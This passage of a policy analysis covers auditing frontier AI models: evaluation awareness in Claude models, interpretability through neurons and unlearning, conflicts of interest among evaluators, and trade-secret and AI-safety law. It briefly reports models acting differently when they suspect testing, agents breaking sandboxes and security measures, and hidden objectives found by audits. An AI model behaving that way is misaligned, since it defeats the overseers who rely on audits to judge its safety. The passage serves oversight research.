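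The published results also let readers check little. Anthropic reported that 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 6 or higher for test awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a second AI scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong contributor tried to work out what this meant for safety. The contributor complains of confusing wording and incomplete results, and says that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

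That information matters more with each model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. METR, Frontier Design and the British institute tested the underlying model before its release. Anthropic lists this external testing and its own interpretability research as separate sources of evidence.

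Outsiders can test Anthropic's methods, however. The company released the code for natural language autoencoders and put working examples for several open-weight models on a public website. A researcher could give one of those models a secret and see whether the autoencoder's text includes it or something made up. This would help show how far to trust the method, but it would not confirm any finding about Mythos Preview. METR's team at Anthropic might come closer to confirming one, although outsiders would find it hard to repeat the analysis because Anthropic refuses to disclose its models' architecture.

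An outside expert can also ask an insider to run an experiment. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) assesses an Anthropic report that applied a theory of human consciousness to Claude. Dehaene and Naccache put several rounds of questions to Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, and the company changed the report partly in response. Anthropic gained expertise in the theory that it may have lacked, and the two commentators influenced the research without a copy of the model or computing power of their own. This works for scientific commentary, where both sides want a better paper, but an auditor who suspected the developer of hiding something could hardly rely on the developer's own staff to run the experiment and report the result.

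### Practising on open-weight models

More people can learn interpretability, because open-weight models provide plenty to practise on, and research on them can be as revealing as research on closed ones. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines attempts to make models forget how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap worked at Anthropic but used only open-weight models, so outsiders can repeat the study.

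Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports on 23 models that other researchers had put through "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge and leave the rest intact. The models' scores had dropped towards chance on a standard multiple-choice test of 1,987 questions, so the knowledge seemed to be gone. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

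They also looked inside the models to find out why. After unlearning by the methods that did best on the standard test, certain units reacted 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about cybersecurity, which disrupted how the model calculated its answers. In some models, restoring a small group of altered units brought back the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen ones did almost nothing. The study did not test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack, but its results give auditors good reason to distrust a developer who offers a low test score as proof that knowledge has been removed from a model.

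An auditor could repeat the first measurement on a closed model if the developer revealed the probability of each answer. The second would require the weights from before and after unlearning. An auditor who has learned on open-weight models knows what to ask for, but the developer can still refuse to provide it.

Open-weight models are also getting closer to frontier models in size, though they are still some months behind in ability. Delaney and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers could improve interpretability techniques without using the largest models, which made the field suitable for universities. Researchers who want to work on the largest open-weight models now need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, which nearly fills the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips.

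Whether the skill carries over to closed models depends on how much they differ from open ones. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that outsiders can't tell whether the newest techniques work on models with secret architectures, though it says at least some should transfer. Developers could easily reduce this uncertainty by saying which open-weight model most resembles their own, without disclosing their model's exact size, but even that would give rivals some information.

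### Public tools and training programmes

People who want to start doing interpretability no longer have to build everything themselves. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, hosts sparse autoencoders and tools for tracing circuits. Its contributors include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Goodfire, Alibaba and Fudan University, as well as individuals such as the researcher David Chanin, who made at least five of the collections on the site.

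These tools save newcomers most of the engineering and some of the computing. A student can look up a feature that Google DeepMind needed its data centres to find, and see which texts activate it. But a sparse autoencoder for Gemma doesn't work on Claude, because each one is trained on a particular model's activations. For a closed model, the developer or the auditor has to train a new autoencoder, and the auditor needs the developer's help to do so.

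Beginners can produce a small study quickly. A candidate for MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research under experienced mentors, spent about 20 hours on the study behind *Do we need sparsity afterall?*. The candidate used a public library and a Gemma model with 2 billion weights to look for small groups of neurons that control the model's answers. The candidate acknowledges that the results come from one model and a few kinds of prompt, and that many of the interpretations are vague. Learning the basic methods therefore doesn't take years, but learning to recognise a wrong interpretation probably takes much longer, and that skill matters more in an audit.

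Mentors can pass on some of the knowledge that never gets published. Shone did the research on neurons and unlearning in the Anthropic Fellows Program, so she could learn from the company's own researchers. Such programmes can produce experts faster than PhDs can, but when a developer runs one, its researchers choose who gets in and help choose what they study. Unless evaluators, universities and governments can offer graduates attractive jobs, training more people may mostly enlarge the developers' teams.

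### Handing the work to AI agents

Even a well-staffed team could not examine every part of a large model by hand. GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons. One person spending ten minutes on each would need 51,200 hours, or more than 25 years at 2,000 hours a year. At the same rate, ten million neurons would take more than 800 years.

AI agents can now do much of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire used agents to run experiments on a model's neurons and describe each one. They checked the descriptions by having another model use them to predict when each neuron would react. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to help choose neurons relevant to a safety question. Earlier, in Anthropic's auditing game, agents sometimes found a hidden objective without human help.

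Agents are improving quickly, and the cause of concentration they are most likely to reduce is the need for expert labour. They don't reduce the need for access, because an agent can't examine activations that the developer won't record. An auditor may also be unable to use the best agent available. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, relied on OpenAI's own model to read its logs. An auditor who suspects that a model deceives people should hesitate to let that model examine itself.

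With AI agents, a small team no longer needs dozens of specialists to label neurons. It does need a few who can design a check that would expose a wrong label, and those specialists are now the scarce ones. In *AuditBench*, the agent had useful features available but still asked the wrong questions.

### Can researchers read single neurons?

In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that one of the most expensive steps in interpretability may be unnecessary. Each layer of a language model contains many small units called neurons. A neuron computes one number, a, and adds

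a × w

to the layer's list of activations, where w is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to that neuron. If w is (0.2, −0.1, 0.5) and a is 3, the neuron adds (0.6, −0.3, 1.5). If a is negative, it adds the opposite. Researchers call the positive and negative sides the neuron's two poles and study them separately.

For years, most researchers thought that neurons were too muddled to interpret individually. A famous neuron in an early image model reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign that models pack unrelated concepts together, the problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve. Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence before joining Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and now thinks he misread it. The neuron seems to detect a pointed V shape that cats' faces and the fronts of cars share.

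Cammarata also audited Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. He estimated that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and says the percentages depend on how strong a neuron's reaction must be to count, and on what counts as one job.

News reports compare this figure with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Since the model has not changed, most of the improvement must come from better tools and a different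 idea of what counts as a meaning.

Tigges and colleagues then studied another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Replacing the neuron with a simulation based on its description recovered 73% of the recoverable loss from switching it off.

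These results are good but not enough for an audit. Distinguishing the texts that most strongly activate a neuron from random ones is fairly easy, but an auditor would have to distinguish lies from honest statements on the same subject. The rare behaviour the auditor is looking for could also be in the missing 27% or in the weak activations that the researchers switched off.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain why earlier researchers may have found neurons so confusing in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B reacts to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about a Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, because the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. The automatic description of what activates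 the neuron never mentions "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Auditors would save money by using a model's own neurons, because they would not have to train a second model to separate the concepts. Arora and colleagues showed in January 2026 that neurons could describe a model's computations as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they published their code for tracing circuits. The remaining computation can be modest. Tigges and colleagues examined how their model's neurons reacted to 10 billion tokens of text. The model uses about 3 billion weights for each token, with roughly two operations per weight, so one pass through the text takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single chip performing 200 trillion operations a second would need about three and a half days. Using AI agents to describe the neurons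 would cost extra.

Studying neurons instead of learned features could also make it easier for auditors to check one another's work. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams that used learned features to map the same model got different results. Two auditors may still disagree about what a neuron does, but they are at least studying the same one.

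Neurons are useful but not clearly better than other tools. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as existing methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted in open-weight models by fine-tuning, which is encouraging after the poor results of several white-box tools in *AuditBench*. This last method compares every neuron with the same neuron in the model before fine-tuning, so an auditor would need an earlier version of a closed model as well as the finished one.

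Other researchers are less impressed by Cammarata's essay than the headlines suggest. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

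Nanda's more serious objection is that understanding each neuron doesn't guarantee understanding the whole model. A neuron for pointed objects may be harmless on its own but form part of a dangerous plan when active together with another neuron. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion possible pairs, and far more combinations of three or four. Neurons that are easy to interpret would therefore help auditors follow up a suspicion, but wouldn't let them certify that there is nothing else to find.

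They could also make developers more cautious about access. Neurons are part of a model's design, so their labels can reveal details of it, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder are numbered arbitrarily. Shone and Dunlap call the "John" neuron L28 n2760, so a reader can tell from the label that the model has at least 28 layers and at least 2,760 neurons in one of them. A list of every neuron would reveal the exact figures, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. A developer could replace the labels with random codes, but an auditor who wants to trace a computation from layer to layer needs to know which neurons come first.

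## Can the few capable auditors be independent?

Unlike most scarce experts, AI auditors can't set their own terms. They need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model, and the developer can usually release it without an outside audit. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, says the companies "have all the bargaining power".

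For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, although the evaluators' own standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with only four days. It disclosed these limits, so readers can give the results less weight, but it had no way to make OpenAI wait.

### What auditors have to lose

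Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that falls out with one loses access to much of what it exists to study. This can influence evaluators even if the developer never threatens them. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is also why evaluators put up with short testing periods and limited access. METR has admitted that worries about future invitations affected how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face incident.

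Auditors and developers also hire from the same small group of people. Robin Bloomfield, a co-founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they assess. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to assess it leniently. One who has just left a developer may still own its shares or be judging systems that former teammates built. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, which should make its staff less tempted to leave, but developers can also offer shares.

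Donors may have a stake in the results too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman maps the connections among AI companies, charities and the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators that call themselves independent. He asks how the public would feel if oil companies were in the same position.

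It is hard to predict how such donors would bias an evaluator. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if evaluators are lenient with Anthropic or harsh with OpenAI, while a donor who fears AI may prefer alarming reports about both. Donors also don't decide which evaluators get access to a developer. Their influence is therefore probably weaker than the developers', but readers can't judge it unless they know what the donors own.

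### Goodfire

Goodfire, the interpretability company that OpenAI chose as one of its four embedded assessors, has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. SVDaily lists Anthropic among the investors in Goodfire's $50 million funding round of April 2025 and quotes a statement of support from Dario Amodei. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, says Anthropic invested $1 million, or 2% of the round.

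Goodfire raised a further $150 million in February 2026. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) doesn't name Anthropic among the investors in that round, but its list ends with "and others", so it is unclear whether Anthropic invested again or still holds its original shares. A million dollars is very little in a company that investors valued at $1.25 billion, so the investment alone is weak evidence that Anthropic has any influence over Goodfire.

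The company drew its team partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including the former OpenAI researcher Nick Cammarata. Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. None of this shows that former employees favour their old companies, and someone who left on bad terms might judge their old company more harshly than an outsider would.

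The claim that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire comes from one report, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, which IT之家 and Mowshowitz both repeat. The report's sources are unnamed people familiar with the talks. By their account, OpenAI approached Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while it was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A senior executive suggested buying the company for more than $5 billion, or some other business arrangement. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

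If this account is right, the refusal was good for the supply of auditors, because a sale would have turned one of the largest groups of outside interpretability researchers into OpenAI employees. But Goodfire had a commercial reason to refuse, and its plan depends on keeping developers as customers. It also knows that a customer that once considered buying it for $5 billion might consider it again.

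These ties matter less while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, as it does now. OpenAI can decide whether to let a company Anthropic has invested in see its models, and it can check whether the advice is good. The ties would matter much more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's findings to the public as independent evidence of safety. Goodfire would also have a new conflict of interest if it later audited a model whose training it had helped to debug, because it would be judging its own work.

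### Accenture's sales and METR's access

Accenture has a much larger business interest in Anthropic than Anthropic has in Goodfire. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic expanded a partnership to sell Claude to large organisations. Anthropic (2025) said they would create a joint business group, train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and invest together in a centre to design new products. Nine months later, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. A damaging report by Faculty could therefore hurt sales at its own parent company. According to NPR, neither company's press release about the evaluation addressed this.

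CNBC (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was also funding Accenture's evaluation directly because it considered the work important and urgent, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. These ties don't show that Faculty's staff will be lenient with Anthropic. But regulators had the same concern about accounting firms that earned most of their revenue from consulting, and Accenture's sales partnership gives outsiders good reason to ask for more evidence than a summary of Faculty's conclusions.

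METR avoids most of these financial ties. It told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than five times its total contributions in 2024. METR lists foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

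METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier appeal to donors, its founder Elizabeth Barnes said METR would consider gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any gift made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

METR still accepts free use of the developers' models, for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It has disclosed that this, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship" with the companies. Refusing payment therefore leaves most of its dependence on the developers in place, because METR could probably pay for much of its computing with its $71 million in commitments, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

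METR has nevertheless published findings that its hosts can't have welcomed, including gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. Huawei's inspectors also reported faults while the company was paying them. An evaluator that depends on a developer can still be honest, but readers need some way to check that it is.

### The Forum's rules and their critic

The main set of rules that evaluators have adopted is AEF-1, a voluntary standard of about 19 pages from the AI Evaluator Forum. It covers access, independence and reporting. On conflicts of interest, it has four relevant provisions:

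- The developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation.
- Disclosure includes shares in the evaluator that a competitor of the developer owns.
- A checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum's work pointed him to this standard. He responded on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which describes the standard's gaps.

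His strongest criticism is that the checklist covers only current jobs. An evaluator who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract with it last week, or has a job offer from it could still truthfully answer "no". Scientific journals usually ask about the past as well. PNAS, for instance, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous four years.

He gives three real cases. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of the same model. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

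Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, so OpenAI could control Anthropic's auditor and vice versa. His example is Goodfire, though he acknowledges that it isn't clear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over it. Other gaps concern shares owned by siblings or parents, and stakes in AI companies held by an evaluator's donors. He adds that the standard can't address a developer's power to withhold future access.

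The best reply is that the general duty to disclose is broader than the checklist. A pending job offer is plainly a potential conflict, whether or not the checklist covers it. Under METR's policy, staff are supposed to write down every possible conflict and consider whether reading it would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less. The policy seems to have worked in the first of Bak-Coleman's cases, since he learned of the job talks from the disclosures in METR's report.

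SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, also goes further than the checklist. It discloses whether a developer paid for an assessment, refuses any payment that depends on the results, and doesn't let a developer redact a finding because it is unfavourable. It published these principles before Bak-Coleman's criticism, so they don't address his points about recent employment or donors.

This reply is only partly convincing, because a general duty leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant. The missing mention of the former OpenAI job shows why a specific question would help. Bak-Coleman's cases show that ties exist, but not that anyone softened a finding. Still, the gaps he identifies would be easy to close. Extending the checklist to cover the past four years, pending job offers, relatives' shares and donors' stakes would give readers better information without excluding any auditor.

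Excluding experts with conflicts of interest has drawbacks. Bak-Coleman cites a useful compromise from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. An expert with ties to a company that sells a competing drug can join the discussion of a medical guideline but can't vote on the recommendations affected by that conflict.

### Twelve auditors and four developers

Developers' safeguards against trade-secret leaks also exclude some auditors. For example, a rule discussed in Anthropic's and OpenAI's talks with evaluators would stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

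An invented example shows how such rules can affect a small field. Suppose only twelve people can audit a frontier model's internals, and there are four developers, A, B, C and D. An audit takes three people three months, so the twelve can complete 16 audits a year. Eight of the auditors used to work for the developers, two at each.

| Rule in the invented example | People available for A's next audit | Audits possible in a year |
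|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 12 | 16 |
| Each person audits only one developer | 3 | 16 |
| Everyone changes developer after each audit, with nine months' wait | 3 | 4 |
| No former employee of any developer | 4 | 4 |
| No former employees, and each person audits only one developer | At most 4 | 4, all at the same developer |

Under exclusivity, the twelve auditors can do as many audits as before, but developer A can use only three of them. If one falls ill, nobody can take over, and if the three miss something, no second team can check their work. If only two of the twelve know how to suppress a model's awareness of a test, at least two developers have no auditor with that skill.

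Exclusivity also makes auditors more dependent on the developer they audit. Auditors who can work only for A lose all their work if they offend it, rather than the quarter they would lose if they could work for all four developers. A rule that protects A's secrets therefore gives A more power over its auditors.

A waiting period between audits would cut the number of audits from 16 to four, because each person would work for three months and then wait for nine. During the wait, auditors could teach or practise on open-weight models, but someone would have to pay them. Making auditors wait before they take a job with a developer they have examined would protect their independence without immediately reducing the number of audits. But it would make auditing less attractive to people who hope to join a developer later, so it might shrink the field over time.

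Rules for independence can also conflict with rules for secrecy. To keep an audit of A independent, A's two former employees should stay out of it, which leaves ten people. Those two can then audit only B, C and D, the rivals that would most like to know how A trains its models. The only way to fully meet both concerns is to exclude former employees from every audit, which leaves four of the twelve. If each of those four may also serve only one developer, they can staff only one team, and the other three developers get no audit.

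The real number of evaluators isn't so different from twelve, although an audit of a company's conduct doesn't need the same skills. CNBC reported that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and six of them are now embedded at Anthropic. If four developers each wanted six dedicated people, METR would need to assign about half its staff, including people in operations and policy.

METR's alternative is to share a developer's secrets only with the staff who need them. It sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed (METR, 2026). A METR team working at OpenAI could then ask colleagues for help with a method without telling them what it had found in OpenAI's code. This divides the pool of auditors much less than a ban does. But the developer has to trust barriers it can't see, and anyone who supervises several teams may still learn secrets from each.

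### What could change the balance

Training more auditors would ease the shortage but wouldn't make them independent. If there were fifty capable firms instead of a few, a developer could choose the most agreeable one, so who selects the auditor matters more as the field grows.

Pooled funding would address auditors' financial dependence on the developers they audit. Developers, governments or donors would pay into a common fund, which would pay auditors regardless of their findings. In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published a plan for funding independent assessments, which argues that many assessors are small and so can easily become dependent on the companies they examine. A fund could also increase the number of auditors by paying for training and for the months auditors spend waiting between work for one developer and the next. It wouldn't change the risk to developers' secrets, since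 the same people would see the same information. Nor would it help an auditor whom a developer refuses to invite back.

For auditors to be independent, someone other than the developers would have to assign them. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, auditors who rely on developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". If a neutral body chose the team, an auditor could offend A without losing its next job there. The body could also reserve the rarest specialists for the audits that need them, and avoid sending someone straight from A's training code to B's. In the example, it could check each assignment for conflicts and still use all twelve people, whereas a general ban would rule out many of them.

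Developers would object to the body choosing who sees their trade secrets. The body could let each developer reject a proposed auditor for a stated reason, such as the auditor's pending job at a rival. It would have to limit these objections, because a developer that could reject anyone would in effect be choosing its auditor again. No voluntary arrangement is likely to give the body this much control, since a developer that disliked an assignment could leave.

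Having several auditors for each developer, as the Forum recommends, would make leniency riskier, because one team might publish what another had left out. But this works only if their tasks overlap. OpenAI's four assessors have separate assignments, so none checks another's conclusions. Overlap is also hard to staff in a small field. Two teams of three at each of the four developers would need 24 people at once, twice as many as the example has. If the second team came after the first, twelve would be enough, but six people instead of three would then know each developer's secrets.

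Rotation protects against friendships that grow over long postings, but it is the worst of these remedies at keeping secrets. If the four teams in the example changed places every three months, all twelve people would know something about all four developers' methods within a year. The nine-month wait would slow this down, but three quarters of the audits would not get done.

A sensible arrangement would apply strict independence rules to work that many people can do, such as checking whether a developer ran the tests it had promised. The body that assigns auditors could rotate them often and exclude anyone who had recently worked for the developer, because it could find replacements. These auditors would also learn fewer of the training methods that rivals want.

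The cardiologists' approach makes more sense for interpretability, where replacements are rare. A former OpenAI engineer could help an audit team record the activations of an OpenAI model, while colleagues without such ties decided what the results meant. The report would disclose the engineer's old job.

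## What do laws require, and who should do the examining?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and decided what to show them, which the voluntary White House accord allowed. Only a law can require a developer to admit an auditor it doesn't want. Trade-secret law gives limited support to the objection developers could raise, that such a law would expose their trade secrets.

### What trade-secret law protects

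The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, define a trade secret in much the same way. The information must not be generally known or easy to find out, must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished weights and training recipes easily meet these conditions. The case for treating an embarrassing test result as a trade secret is weaker, because a rival gains little from knowing it.

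The owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who gets it by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or who uses or reveals it in breach of a duty. Unlike a patent holder, the owner cannot stop a rival from using the same training method if the rival worked it out independently.

Showing a trade secret to an auditor doesn't normally end its legal protection, as long as the auditor has a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that owners lose their rights when they disclose a secret to people who have no such duty. A confidentiality agreement is also one of the reasonable steps the law expects owners to take to protect a secret. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information on these terms with accountants, possible buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists they pay to break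 into their systems.

In the Monsanto case, the company had been required to submit data about its pesticides, including trade secrets, to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that if the agency disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential, it could be taking Monsanto's property and might owe compensation. A law that requires developers to show their secrets to an inspector bound by confidentiality is therefore much easier to defend than one that makes those secrets public.

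Enforcement is a bigger problem for developers than legal status. A developer that suspected a leak would have to prove that the auditor had passed the developer's method to a rival and that the rival hadn't discovered it independently. The European directive also leaves employees free to use skills and experience they gained honestly in earlier jobs. Trade-secret law therefore gives developers little protection against losing know-how through auditors.

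In the United States, no one, including an auditor, is liable under trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority the clearest power to look inside a model. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the Act, or when the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or activations, but the quoted wording seems broad enough to cover both.

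A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to impose such fines from August 2026. Developers must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, including the model's architecture, number of weights and main training design choices. The AI Office can therefore demand the architecture that Anthropic withholds even from METR.

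Under Article 78, everyone who applies the Act must protect trade secrets. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure what they receive. The Commission can conduct an evaluation with its own staff or appoint outside experts, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers.

These powers allow investigations of particular models, while regular testing comes under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for, and to have appropriate access, information and time, with 20 business days as a guide for the time. Access can include model internals when the test calls for it, but for outside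 teams the developer also weighs the risk to the model's security, so its own staff are likely to see more.

Appendix 3.5 also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception is hard to avoid when experts are scarce, but it makes the requirement weakest where qualified evaluators are hardest to find.

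For models already on the market, another part of the Code requires signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. This list does not include activations or gradients. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, which protects the tests.

Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" access under the Code can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these standards to their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. They suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when abilities change dramatically or the decision to release depends on the result. This scale is sensible, but until the Commission adopts something like it, a developer can offer black-box access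 to a major new model and argue that this was appropriate.

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require a particular kind of assessor or access to model internals. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires an outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

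Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Pritzker signed the requirement into law in July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, but it starts only in January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes this as an audit of the developer's compliance with the act. An auditor can do much of that work with documents and interviews.

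California has begun to regulate the auditors themselves. An early version of SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state had accredited. That version failed, but the legislature passed a much weaker one, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary status called independent verification organisation. Before granting it, a state agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help shape the criteria for their own auditors.

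SB 813 gives these organisations no right of access and explicitly does not require developers to hire one. Instead of the promised protection from lawsuits, the bill now makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, auditors must register before conducting a "covered" AI audit in California. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an audit firm can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject being audited at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job at the audited company for a year after the audit, according to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during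 the audit.

Both laws define a covered audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A team that trained probes to detect lying but didn't assess the developer's compliance would probably fall outside this definition. If so, California would regulate compliance auditors more closely than people who examine the model itself.

Newsom may go further. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he issued nine days later, cites recent cases of AI agents defeating security measures. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order brings forward the deadline for publishing the criteria for verification organisations to May 2027. The order doesn't itself oblige developers to admit anyone, but it gives state agencies until 16 November to advise whether the law should require such organisations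 to work inside frontier developers. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* says they would carry out regular audits and evaluations.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks are good enough.

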